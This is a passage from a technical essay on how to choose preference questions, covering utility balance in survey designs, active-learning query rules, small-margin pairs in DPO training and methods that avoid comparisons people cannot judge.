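The behavioural objection is that people answer balanced questions less consistently, which raises the error variance and lowers β. Health economists tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Respondents chose between treatment and no treatment for a hypothetical condition, with each option described by three attributes. The economists paired the options using a standard orthogonal design, at random, or so that the options were balanced in utility and neither dominated the other. The underlying weights were the same in all three versions, but balance made the answers more random, which offset some of the precision it should add in theory.

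Hauser and Toubia found something similar when people rated how strongly they preferred one laptop bag to another. They randomly assigned 80 respondents to questions that a program balanced using each person's earlier answers, and 88 to fixed orthogonal questions. Response error was 16% larger with the balanced questions. Hauser and Toubia found no evidence in these data for other researchers' suggestion that people make fewer errors on close comparisons because they find them more interesting or spend longer on them.

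Statistically efficient designs may also change how people decide. Jonker and colleagues warn that they can tire respondents, make them drop out, or lead them to use simple rules instead of weighing all the attributes. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people answered questions from two designs. The more efficient design had eight questions and used only the top and bottom levels of each attribute. On these questions, 60% of respondents always decided by a single attribute, most of them by choosing the cheapest plan. When these people answered four questions from the less efficient design, a third broke their rule at least once.

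The efficient design may have been too demanding for some people, as the researchers concluded, but ordinary preferences could produce the same pattern. Someone who cares a lot about money might take the cheapest plan whenever the price difference is as large as possible, and consider the quality of care when the difference is smaller. The efficient design also assumed zero weights instead of using priors to balance utility, and it gained its efficiency by making the options differ in every attribute. The results are therefore better evidence about minimal overlap than about utility balance.

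The choice of design may hardly matter when the sample is large enough. *Comparing Designs for Choice Experiments* tested four designs made without priors, with 320 respondents per design and 16 questions per person. The design was fairly unimportant for the standard logistic model, although differences appeared in smaller samples. Bliemer and Rose recommend efficient designs especially for groups that are hard to recruit, such as pilots, physicians or patients with a particular disease. In a small survey of physicians, both the gain in information from balance and the loss from noisier answers would matter more.

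### When the better design on paper loses

Suppose a clinic wants to know how patients weigh waiting time against price. The priors are 1 unit of utility for each week saved and 1 for each $10 saved. Option A is always quicker and more expensive than option B, and each design has two questions:

| | Balanced design | Easier design |
|---|---|---|
| First question: A compared with B | 3 weeks quicker, $20 more | 3 weeks quicker, $10 more |
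| Second question: A compared with B | 2 weeks quicker, $30 more | 1 week quicker, $30 more |
| Utility gap in each question | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing the better option if β = 1 | 73% | 88% |
| D-error if β = 1 in both designs | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| D-error if β falls to 0.8 in the balanced design only | 1.46 | 1.19 |

The fifth row can be checked using the balanced design. Its two questions have feature differences (3, −2) and (2, −3), and p(1 − p) is 0.197 for both. Adding the two tables of products gives a matrix with determinant 25, so det(F) is 0.197² × 25, or about 0.97. The D-error is 1/√det(F).

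In theory, 85 people answering the balanced questions provide as much information as 100 people answering the easier ones. But the information also depends on β², so if people answer the balanced questions less consistently and β is 20% lower, the clinic needs 123 people to match those 100. A fall in β of only about 10% would cancel the advantage. A 16% increase in the spread of errors, as in the laptop-bag ratings, would lower β by about 14%.

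Hauser and Toubia prove a related result, that the best questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. In the formula for the best gap, β multiplies g, so if β is half what the researcher assumed, the options should be twice as far apart. A pilot could lead the researcher to overestimate β. A pilot designed with zero priors probably contains many easy questions, and people may answer less consistently in the more balanced main survey.

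### Designs that allow for complexity

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting β vary with question difficulty when they compare designs. In *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek made β depend on the entropy of each question and searched for the design with the lowest D-error under that assumption. They compared this design with one that had the same priors and number of questions but assumed a constant β.

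They repeated this comparison in eight settings, four with 15 two-option questions and four with 6 three-option questions. In each setting, they drew 120 sets of true weights, simulated 100 respondents for each set, and measured how far the estimates were from the truth. The designs that allowed for complexity reduced the total error by 20% to 36%. In the three-option settings, the error in the preference weights alone fell by 35% to 40%.

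These large gains don't show that researchers should avoid near ties. The simulated respondents answered least consistently at moderate complexity, a pattern Swait and Adamowicz found in some of their data. In one setting, the formula makes β about 0.87 when one of two options has an 88% chance of being chosen, 1.13 when the two are tied, and 2.6 at a three-way tie. The best design for such respondents may well contain more near ties, whereas the 2005 experiment found that balance made real answers noisier. The simulated respondents also behaved exactly as the improved designs assumed, so a real survey would probably gain less.

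Danthurebandara and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong pattern. When consistency fell steadily as complexity rose, a design made for the pattern with a dip in the middle lost 16% in accuracy on average. The opposite mistake reduced accuracy more, so they recommend always assuming the dip. That is a sensible default for a researcher with no other evidence, but one whose pilot shows a steady fall could do better by designing for that pattern.

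### Current practice

Efficient designs are now common. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review, found that 13 of 25 choice experiments on its subject used designs that minimise or nearly minimise the D-error. Researchers also still cite the four principles. *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices*, a study of blood donors, states that a design satisfying all four has maximum D-efficiency. The calculation above contradicts this for perfect utility balance.

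Newer guidance treats balance as a by-product of a low D-error. ChoiceMetrics recommends some balance but not too much. Bliemer and Rose advise setting uncertain priors at or near zero, since bad priors can make a design inefficient. Choice Modelling Academy's *Efficient designs* (2025), a set of teaching slides, recommends an algorithm that can exclude questions with a dominant option, keep the options realistic and impose attribute overlap. Dominant options waste questions, and transport researchers have shown that they also affect the estimated consistency of answers and can bias the weights.

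Requiring some attributes to be equal in each pair reverses the principle of minimal overlap. *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life* combines this required overlap with an efficient design. The researchers created ten versions of the survey with 15 questions each and updated their priors after pilots with 145 and 294 people.

The usual D-error assumes a constant β, and overlap doesn't correct that assumption. A pilot can help if it includes both close and easy questions and repeats some of each. The researcher can then estimate how much less consistently people answer the close questions and check whether the balanced design still performs better.

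## Selection rules that seek near ties

Survey designers deliberately balance the options in a question. Some adaptive learners ask questions with equally close options as a side effect of scoring each possible question by how unpredictable its answer is.

### Uncertainty sampling

*Uncertainty sampling* is the simplest rule of this kind. The learner predicts the answer for every available pair and asks about the one whose prediction is closest to 50:50. If the learner keeps a single best estimate of the weights, the chosen pair is the one with the smallest estimated utility gap.

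The rule comes from work on classification, such as sorting articles by topic. It makes sense there because an article that a half-trained classifier can't label with confidence is usually easy for a human reader, who can therefore label it reliably. But in preference learning, a pair with an estimated gap of zero is probably hard for the person to judge too.

Suppose the kitchen robot's best estimate of its owner's preferred speed is 5.5 m/s. With the utilities used earlier, the robot predicts that the owner will choose 8 m/s over 2 m/s 65% of the time, and 5.1 m/s over 4.9 m/s 50.5% of the time. Uncertainty sampling therefore picks the second question, although its answer reveals almost nothing about the preferred speed. The two questions score equally only if the estimate is exactly 5 m/s.

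Shen and colleagues describe the rule as exploring a *level set* of the reward, a set of options that the current model scores equally. Some pairs from the same level set are near ties by similarity, and others are near ties by tradeoff, which are often far more informative. Uncertainty sampling scores both kinds the same, so whether it selects informative pairs depends on which pairs are available.

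### Volume removal

In the late 2010s, many robotics researchers chose queries with a rule called *volume removal*. During each Bayesian update, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 100% until the learner rescales them. This shortfall is the "volume removed", and the rule picks the query with the largest expected shortfall.

The trouble is that a query can remove a lot of volume without favouring any candidate over another. Here are two queries for a learner with four equally likely candidates, when the person picks the first option:

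| | Two identical options | A decisive question |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before the answer | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| After the answer, before rescaling | 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 25%, 25%, 0%, 0% |
| Volume removed | 50% | 50% |
| After rescaling | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same option twice is always a best possible query under this rule. Suppose a query has K options, and the learner expects the person to choose them with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_K. If the person chooses option 1, the total shrinks to q₁, so the volume removed is 1 − q₁. Averaging over the possible answers gives

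expected volume removed = q₁(1 − q₁) + … + q_K(1 − q_K) = 1 − (q₁² + … + q_K²)

If K probabilities add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K when the probabilities are all equal. The expected volume removed is therefore at most 1 − 1/K. A query with K identical options reaches this maximum, because the person picks each option with probability 1/K.

The volume removal formula contains only the learner's predictions. With two options it reduces to 2q₁(1 − q₁), which is highest at 50:50. Volume removal therefore ranks queries in the same order as uncertainty sampling when the learner averages its predictions over all the candidates. Information gain also subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so a query with identical options scores zero, the lowest possible score.

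Volume removal had nevertheless worked fairly well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation. The search tended to get stuck at a query that scored well on volume removal but not highest. That query was often more informative than the top-scoring one, so a better search algorithm could have made the robot's questions worse.

Volume removal also had a theoretical guarantee that choosing one question at a time removes nearly as much volume as planning the whole sequence. Bıyık and colleagues at first claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, but corrected this in their 2020 article because information gain lacks a mathematical property that the proof needs. The article also points out that the guarantee for volume removal reveals little about learning, since it concerns the volume before rescaling. A robot could satisfy it perfectly without learning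 anything by showing the same movement twice in every question.

### What these questions cost in practice

The same 2019 work directly compares information gain with volume removal, which was a leading method at the time. The two methods were first tested on 100 simulated users, each with randomly drawn weights, in four environments: an abstract control problem, a driving simulation, and simulations of a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. Information gain brought the learner's estimates close to the true weights faster in all four.

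The simulated users gave more wrong answers to questions chosen by volume removal than to those chosen by information gain, which led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. Information gain's advantage over volume removal therefore came more from avoiding unusually hard questions than from asking unusually easy ones.

Both rules chose from the same randomly generated queries, so pairs of identical movements would have been rare or absent, but near ties were still enough to slow learning. Bıyık and colleagues also repeated the comparison in three of the environments without restricting the rules to a fixed list of queries, and learning was still faster with information gain.

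They then tested both rules on 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and on 12 people with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

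In the two simulations, participants finally compared two movements, each of which was the best according to the weights that one rule had learned. The results, with differences counted only if they were statistically significant, were:

| | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule's questions were easier? | Information gain | Information gain | Information gain |
| Which rule produced more indistinguishable pairs? | Volume removal | Volume removal | No significant difference |
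| Which final movement did people prefer? | Information gain | Information gain | Not tested |

The final comparison is the most important, because a rule could make questions pleasant without teaching the robot what people want. But that comparison involved only 15 people and one pair of movements per task. Ranking the features beforehand may also have made participants more consistent than ordinary users would be.

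The simulations have a different weakness. Their users followed the same logistic choice model that the learner assumed, which favors information gain because it uses that model to estimate how uncertain a person will be. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. The experiments show that ignoring the person's uncertainty hurt performance, but they don't show that information gain beats every rule that selects close pairs.

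### Near ties that are worth settling

Zhao and Jun, who want the learner to order every pair correctly, make a more careful case for asking about near ties. Their method distinguishes pairs that are close from pairs whose order is still unknown. For each pair, the learner computes a confidence interval for the utility gap and treats the order as unknown only if the interval includes zero.

Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the most *remaining uncertainty*, which is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

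remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

Here are three hypothetical pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

Uncertainty sampling would select C, which has the smallest estimated gap. A rule that chooses the widest interval would select A, although its order is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B. As the intervals shrink, however, a growing share of the unsettled pairs are near ties.

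Their main algorithm plans many questions at once. It divides the questions among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value, across all pairs, of

standard error of the estimated gap / size of the gap

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it drops the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly large, then measures the others more precisely. An easier pair that depends on the same weights may settle an unsettled pair with fewer answers, so the algorithm can ask about the easier pair instead. The simpler algorithm always asks about the unsettled pair itself.

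Zhao and Jun prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the main algorithm stops after a limited number of questions and orders every pair correctly. The proof requires the algorithm to ask all the questions from its main rounds a second time and fit the final weights to the new answers, because the formula for the confidence intervals is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. The simpler algorithm has no such general guarantee.

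The guarantee also requires that people answer exactly as the model predicts, with the same weights every time, and that there are no exact ties. If two options are equally good, no number of answers will identify a better one.

#### How the algorithms performed

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. A language model turned the responses into features, and the learner estimated only their weights. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. D-optimal design, which minimises the D-error used in surveys, started well but then improved little.

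The learner also had to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two existing reward models as judges. The new algorithm did better on average than every alternative, although some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem limited to ranking every pair.

Every pair in the dataset had a single recorded label, so asking about a pair again could only return that label. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether repeated questions about a near tie would reveal what people prefer.

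An artificial test of the main algorithm shows how uncertainty sampling can fail. Of 100 pairs, 60 had large gaps. The other 40 had small gaps and small feature differences, all in one direction that the 60 did not share. Uncertainty sampling asked most of its questions about those 40 and learned little about the other weights. It settled far fewer pairs than the other methods, including random selection.

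### Small-margin pairs in language-model training

Researchers who train language models also disagree about close pairs, but usually about pairs that already have labels. Much of the debate concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO is meant to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The *margin* measures how much training has raised this relative probability, and is negative if training has lowered it.

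Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult pairs make DPO worse. They trained models on one half of a dataset and measured the error on each pair in the other half. This error is high when a pair's margin is small or negative. They repeated this several times and ranked the pairs by average error. Then they trained new models on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models' ratings.

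On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 Turbo 28.9% of the time after this training, compared with 12.5% after DPO on all the data. Part of the gain came from longer responses, and adjusting for length reduced it from about 16 percentage points to 12.

To test whether the difficult pairs had wrong labels, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset. The pairs remained harmful, which suggests that the labels were not mostly wrong. They could still have been nearly random, as one would expect for near ties. If half of the labels are wrong, half will still be wrong after flipping.

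Their explanation is that the difficult pairs are too subtle for the model to learn from. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Purely random labels should not become useful as the model gets bigger, so at least some of the difficult pairs probably contain real information.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used an existing model to calculate each pair's margin and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. On four datasets, one of them with human labels, training on these pairs raised win rates by roughly 1 to 2 percentage points over training on a random 10%.

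This doesn't show that near ties are valuable, because Qi and colleagues count a margin of −5 as smaller than one of 0, so their selection starts with the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label. Their selection also beat a rival method that appears to be Gao and colleagues', but every method had to keep 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues had kept 50% and warned that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples.

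Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply with a different defense of small-margin pairs in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They define the margin as the difference between the ratings that language models gave the two responses. They first confirmed that DPO worked worse on pairs with smaller margins. They suspect that training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

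They therefore used DPO only for pairs with a rating difference of at least 0.5. For the others, about 12% of the data, they used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Gao and colleagues' method. But on a second benchmark, its win rate was 16.6%, below the 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

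The method was also sensitive to the cutoff. When Pang and colleagues raised it to 1.5, about half of the data moved to supervised fine-tuning, and the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

Their result supports keeping the responses in small-margin pairs, but it doesn't support asking people to compare them. Supervised fine-tuning uses the label only to decide which response to imitate. If both responses are about equally good, a wrong label does little harm, and choosing at random might work nearly as well as asking a person.

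*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each pair by an estimate of how much training on it would improve a model's predictions for a separate set of comparisons. Pairs with middle scores gave the steadiest improvement, while those with the lowest scores made the model worse and those with the highest led it to overfit. The scores also depended on the model, so a pair that helped one model could harm another. This may partly explain why the other studies disagree, since they calculated difficulty with different models.

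The benefit of avoiding small margins may also depend on how stable training already is. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random selection sometimes caused the general ability of one 2-billion-parameter model to collapse, with an average loss of about 10 percentage points on standard benchmarks. Their rule, which favours large margins, prevented this.

### What decides between the two sides

Whether to seek near ties depends mostly on where the labels come from. If a label already exists, all that matters is whether training on it helps. If a person still has to provide it, the extra time and errors that near ties cause matter too. The language-model studies defined difficulty by a model's margin or an automated rating, and none measured how hard people found the comparisons. A pair can be difficult for a small language model but easy for a person, and such pairs are good ones to ask people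 about.

Near ties are worth settling mainly when the learner needs a complete ranking. Even then, the learner should query pairs whose order is unknown rather than those with the smallest estimated gaps.

Asking about near ties works only if the errors cancel out over many answers. Suppose one response is better by 0.2, but the other is longer, and people choose as if the extra length added 0.3 to its utility. If β = 1, they will choose the better response only 47.5% of the time, and more answers will make the learner more confident in the wrong order. With a gap of 3 and the same bias, they would still choose the better response 94% of the time. A learner that concentrates on near ties is therefore most exposed to small biases that its noise model leaves out.

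## Selection rules that avoid hard comparisons

A learner can reduce the problems caused by near ties by scoring hard questions lower. Researchers have tried penalising each question, changing the noise model, filtering out pairs that people can't tell apart, and favouring pairs with moderate differences in reward.

### Subtracting a cost

Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost and pick the query with the highest

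score = information gain − cost

The cost of a question can represent the time it takes to answer, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The learner subtracts this cost from the question's information gain, which is measured in bits, so the designer has to decide how many bits a second of the person's time is worth.

Suppose the robot arm that carries utensils can ask one of three questions. In each, the learner knows how far apart the options are in utility but not which is better (with β = 1):

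| | Two whole trips | Two short clips | Two clips with an expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability that the first option is better | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Utility gap | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Time to watch and answer | 40 seconds | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Information gain | 0.72 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Score at 0.01 bits per second | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Score at 0.02 bits per second | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

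Maximizing information gain alone selects the whole trips, although they take five times as long as the short clips. Subtracting a penalty for each second of the person's time favors the short clips once the penalty exceeds about 0.008 bits per second. A designer with a fixed amount of the person's time could divide the gain by the time instead, which requires no penalty. This ranks the short clips first, at 0.06 bits per second, and the whole trips last, at 0.02.

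The cost also determines when the robot stops asking, which is when even the best score is negative. Bıyık and colleagues argue that if the best single question isn't worth asking, no series of further questions is either, because later answers partly repeat information from earlier ones. But their proof assumes the later questions are fixed in advance, while a real learner can wait for an answer before deciding whether to continue.

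The rule can stop too early, although in the simulations it stopped close to the best point in all four environments. Suppose the only available question is the one with the expected winner, and asking it carries a penalty of 0.18 bits. Its score is −0.01, so the rule stops. But there is a 9% chance that the person gives the unexpected answer, which would leave the learner almost evenly divided. Asking again would then be worth 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 bits. That chance adds about 0.05 bits to the value of the first question, more than enough to justify asking it.

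For those simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used an *interpretability cost*:

cost = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

Here ε is a constant, and the differences are absolute values. If two movements differ by 2 in distance from the stove and by 0.5 in distance from the person, the cost is ε − 1.5. If they differ by 2 in both, the cost is ε. The robot therefore favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, much like the survey questions with attribute overlap that people answered more consistently.

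The formula has no weight to balance the simplicity bonus against the information gain. A question with two options can provide at most 1 bit of information, but a pair that differs by 2 in a single feature earns a bonus of 2. The robot could therefore choose questions mostly for their simplicity. The simulations also couldn't show whether simpler questions help, because the simulated users' errors depended only on the utility gap.

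*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) also addresses the burden on the person. Bıyık and colleagues cite it as an example of asking more natural questions.

### Counting the same difficulty twice

Information gain already subtracts the person's uncertainty from the learner's. A designer who adds a penalty for noisy answers is subtracting it a second time, which can make the learner choose worse questions. Here are two questions, again with β = 1:

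| | Open question | Question with an expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability that the first option is better | 50% | 95% |
| Utility gap | 2 | 4 |
| Learner's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 0.352 bits |
| Person's uncertainty | 0.527 bits | 0.130 bits |
| Information gain | 0.473 bits | 0.222 bits |
| Score if the person's uncertainty counts twice | −0.054 | 0.092 |

The learner would gain more than twice as much information from the open question, but the extra penalty makes it ask the other one, whose answer it can already predict with 93% confidence.

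A penalty on hard comparisons makes sense only if it represents something that information gain leaves out, such as time or annoyance. Near ties take longer to answer, so a time penalty lowers their score without counting their noise twice. Annoyance matters because a frustrated person may stop answering.

A penalty can also compensate for a noise model that may be wrong. If people answer close or complicated questions less consistently than the model predicts, information gain will be overestimated for those questions. A designer with data on people's errors would do better to correct the model, because the information gain calculation then discounts each question by the right amount. Otherwise the designer has to guess the size of the penalty.

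### A noise model with a best distance

Nadagouda and colleagues build their view that very different options are also hard to compare into a *confidence-aware response model*. It assumes that each person judges an option by its squared distance D from an ideal point, such as a preferred speed. The person misjudges each D by a random amount whose typical size is proportional to D. The chance of choosing option A over option B is

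P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²))

where σ₀ sets the overall level of noise. For a kitchen robot's owner who prefers 3 m/s, the model compares with the earlier one as follows:

| Question | Chance of choosing the better speed, earlier model | Chance in the confidence-aware model, σ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 52% | 57% |
| 4 or 6 m/s | 69% | 85% |
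| 3 or 7 m/s | 83% | 88% |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 92% | 87% |
| 0 or 10 m/s | 98% | 83% |

In the earlier model, wider questions with the same midpoint are always easier. In the confidence-aware model, a question is most reliable when an option exactly matches the owner's ideal, because D_A is then zero and z reaches its maximum of 1/σ₀.

The learner doesn't know the ideal point, so it places the two options on either side of its best guess, along the direction in which it is most uncertain. As a rough guide, each option should be one standard deviation from that guess. With several features, the standard deviation is the square root of the summed variances. If the preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s, the first question compares about 2.1 m/s with about 7.9 m/s. The options move closer together as the learner's uncertainty shrinks. The exact distance also depends on σ₀, so Nadagouda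 and colleagues find it by numerical search.

The model has a weakness at small distances. The value of z depends only on the ratio of D_A to D_B, so the model predicts that someone who prefers exactly 4.9 m/s would choose it over 5.1 m/s 88% of the time. It predicts the same rate for someone who prefers 3 m/s choosing between 3 and 7 m/s, even though a real owner couldn't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1. The learner will therefore treat answers as reliable even when its options are almost identical. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the model would prevent this.

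Nadagouda and colleagues' assumption that people find very different options hard to compare also needs a direct test. In one experiment, they tuned the steering of a simulated wheeled robot, with a program as the judge. The program became more reliable as the difference in tracking error grew, with no decline for very different options. Their method still produced the lowest tracking error in every setting, which supports their way of constructing questions but not their assumption about people.

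### Filtering out pairs that people can't tell apart

A learner can also use past answers to predict whether a person will be able to choose. Kadokawa and colleagues do this in DAPPER, their method for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Robots usually learn by gradually adjusting a single *policy*, the program that controls their movements, so the clips people compare tend to look alike. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each round of questions and compares its movements with those of earlier policies.

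A separate neural network, the *discriminator*, learns from pairs on which the annotator answered "Can't decide". It estimates the probability D that the annotator could choose between two policies. DAPPER uses this estimate when it trains a new policy, which earns

reward = 0.4 × predicted preference + 0.6 × predicted distinguishability from earlier policies

It also uses D to choose which earlier policy to compare with the new one, with probability proportional to exp(αD). But Kadokawa and colleagues set α to 0.001, and D lies between 0 and 1, so the most distinguishable policy is at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the least distinguishable. By this formula, almost all the benefit must come from training the robot to behave in distinguishable ways.

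In tests of DAPPER, a program took the place of the annotator. In the strictest version, the program couldn't choose between pairs with a gap of 0.4 or less, on the scale from the study of five people. DAPPER learned the target posture, while a version without the distinguishability reward needed more than three times as many questions. The usual single-policy method did not learn the posture within 2,000 questions. When this threshold was raised further, DAPPER eventually failed too, because hardly any pairs were distinguishable.

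DAPPER also did better when the program could decide on every pair, so part of its advantage comes from more varied behaviour rather than easier questions. Producing that variety takes a lot of computing, with about 12 minutes of training per round for ten questions that a person could answer in about 70 seconds. DAPPER still finished in about half the time of the fastest single-policy version because it needed far fewer rounds.

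Mu and colleagues apply a filter to a fixed collection of clips. Their method, CLARIFY, works in four steps:

1. A neural network assigns each clip a position in an abstract space, called an *embedding*. Training moves clips apart if the annotator could rank them and together if the annotator couldn't. It also groups preferred clips with other preferred clips.
2. For each distance in this space, the learner estimates the share of past pairs that were clear, c, and the share that were ambiguous, a.
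3. The learner randomly discards candidate pairs, keeping more of them at distances where clear pairs are common. This is *rejection sampling*. The weight for each distance is the average of max(0, c − a) and c/a, after rescaling each to add up to 1 across all distances.
4. Among the remaining pairs, the learner asks about those on which several reward models disagree most.

For example, if 80%, 60% and 40% of past pairs were clear at three distances, their weights would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

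With a program that skipped close pairs, CLARIFY had the highest average performance on all nine simulated tasks. With a stricter program, it led on eight. The results for three of the tasks, with the less strict program, show how clear questions relate to learning:

| | Dial: clear questions | Dial: success | Hammer: clear questions | Hammer: success | Sweeping: clear questions | Sweeping: success |
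|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 76% | 78% | 63% | 27% | 69% | 68% |
| Selection by disagreement | 32% | 57% | 13% | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| Basic reward model | 47% | 14% | 50% | 0% | 37% | 23% |

The basic reward model received more clear questions than the method that selected questions by disagreement, but it led to much worse performance. This suggests that clear questions alone are not enough, although the methods also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of question choice.

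DAPPER and CLARIFY both learn which pairs to avoid from examples that the annotator couldn't judge, so their early predictions may be poor. Kadokawa and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained on only a few answers could push the robot towards the wrong behaviour.

### Questions that are too easy

Filtering too strictly can slow learning. When Mu and colleagues always chose pairs at the distance most likely to give a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suspect that the selected questions were too similar. When Kadokawa and colleagues raised α, more of the questions were answerable, but they were also less varied, and the robot learned less efficiently.

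A filter for distinguishability also doesn't check whether the learner can already predict the answer. It would still pass a graceful walk paired with a fall long after the learner had learned that people dislike falls. CLARIFY's last step gives some protection because it relies on disagreement between reward models, which is absent when they all predict the same winner.

### Moderate differences through Fisher information

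Shen and colleagues use a rule that gives a low score both to options that are nearly identical and to questions with an obvious winner. It selects the batch of pairs with the highest

det( sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ )

where p is the current reward model's prediction and x again lists the feature differences. Survey designers maximise the same determinant when they minimise the D-error. It also discourages repetition, because a pair that differs in a new way adds more than another copy of a pair already in the batch.

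For a neural reward model, Shen and colleagues treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as features and the last layer as a weighted sum. The rule therefore depends on how well the model already represents the responses. It also relies on the model's predictions, which may be poor early on. If the model predicts 50% for every pair, p(1 − p) is constant, and the rule selects only for large and varied feature differences.

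In Shen and colleagues' experiments, each round started with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, or 22,500 possible pairs. Each selection rule was used to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates. The resulting reward models were tested on ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and on picking the best one. The Fisher information rule kept its advantage on both measures and did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

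But the rule avoids near ties only when the two options are similar. Among pairs with equally large feature differences, it scores exact ties highest, so it may select many tradeoffs that people judge badly. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because reward models, not people, supplied the labels.

The same limitation affects another finding. Every rule became more efficient when it could pair responses to different prompts, and the rule that selected pairs with predictions near 50% improved most. A reward model can instantly score a recipe against an answer about tax law, but a person may have no idea how to compare them.

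### Tests with scripted teachers

Much of the evidence for avoiding hard questions in robotics comes from *scripted teachers*, programs that answer by comparing the options' true scores. Some of these programs make deliberate mistakes to imitate people. For example, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, follow B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, and use a teacher that answers at random when two scores are close. The three robot-learning methods have different scripts:

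| | When the teacher treats a pair as too close | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Kadokawa and colleagues | The gap is no more than 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 on their scale | Answers "Can't decide" |
| Mu and colleagues | The scores differ by less than 50% or 70% of an average clip's score | Skips the question |
| Driss and colleagues | The scores differ by less than 5% or 10% of the higher one | Picks at random |

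PB² trains three policies at once and rewards them for behaving differently from one another, as long as their performance stays close to that of a policy trained only on the learned reward. With a perfect teacher, it did about as well as the strongest competing method, which uses a single policy. When the teacher answered at random on pairs within 10% of each other, PB² scored about 750 on a simulated walking task and the single-policy method scored about 400.

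This shows that PB² performs better *if* close pairs produce useless answers. The experiment can't measure how useless those answers really are, because the script sets that in advance. A method that produces fewer close pairs has an advantage under any such script.

The scripts also switch abruptly from useless answers to perfect ones, whereas people's errors decrease gradually. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants could decide on about 40% of the closest pairs and were usually right, but their scripted teacher gives no preference on any of them, which exaggerates the benefit of avoiding close pairs. However, the scripts never make mistakes above the cutoff, and they treat a difficult tradeoff as easy if the scores are far enough apart.

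Tests with people are more convincing, but they are small. Mu and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 100 human answers per run. It scored 421 on average with CLARIFY's questions and 266 with questions chosen by disagreement. The difference is large, but it comes from one task and three runs of each method.

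## Letting people say that a comparison is too close

A learner that avoids hard questions has to guess which ones the person will find hard. The person can report that a question is hard if the designer adds a skip button or an answer such as "about equal".

### A model of "about equal"

Bıyık and colleagues use a model that builds on one Krishnan published in 1977. As in the logistic choice model, the person perceives the utility gap with some random noise. The new element is a *smallest noticeable difference*, δ. The person picks an option only if it seems better by more than δ, and otherwise answers "about equal". With β = 1 and a gap of g, this gives:

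P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(better option) × P(worse option)

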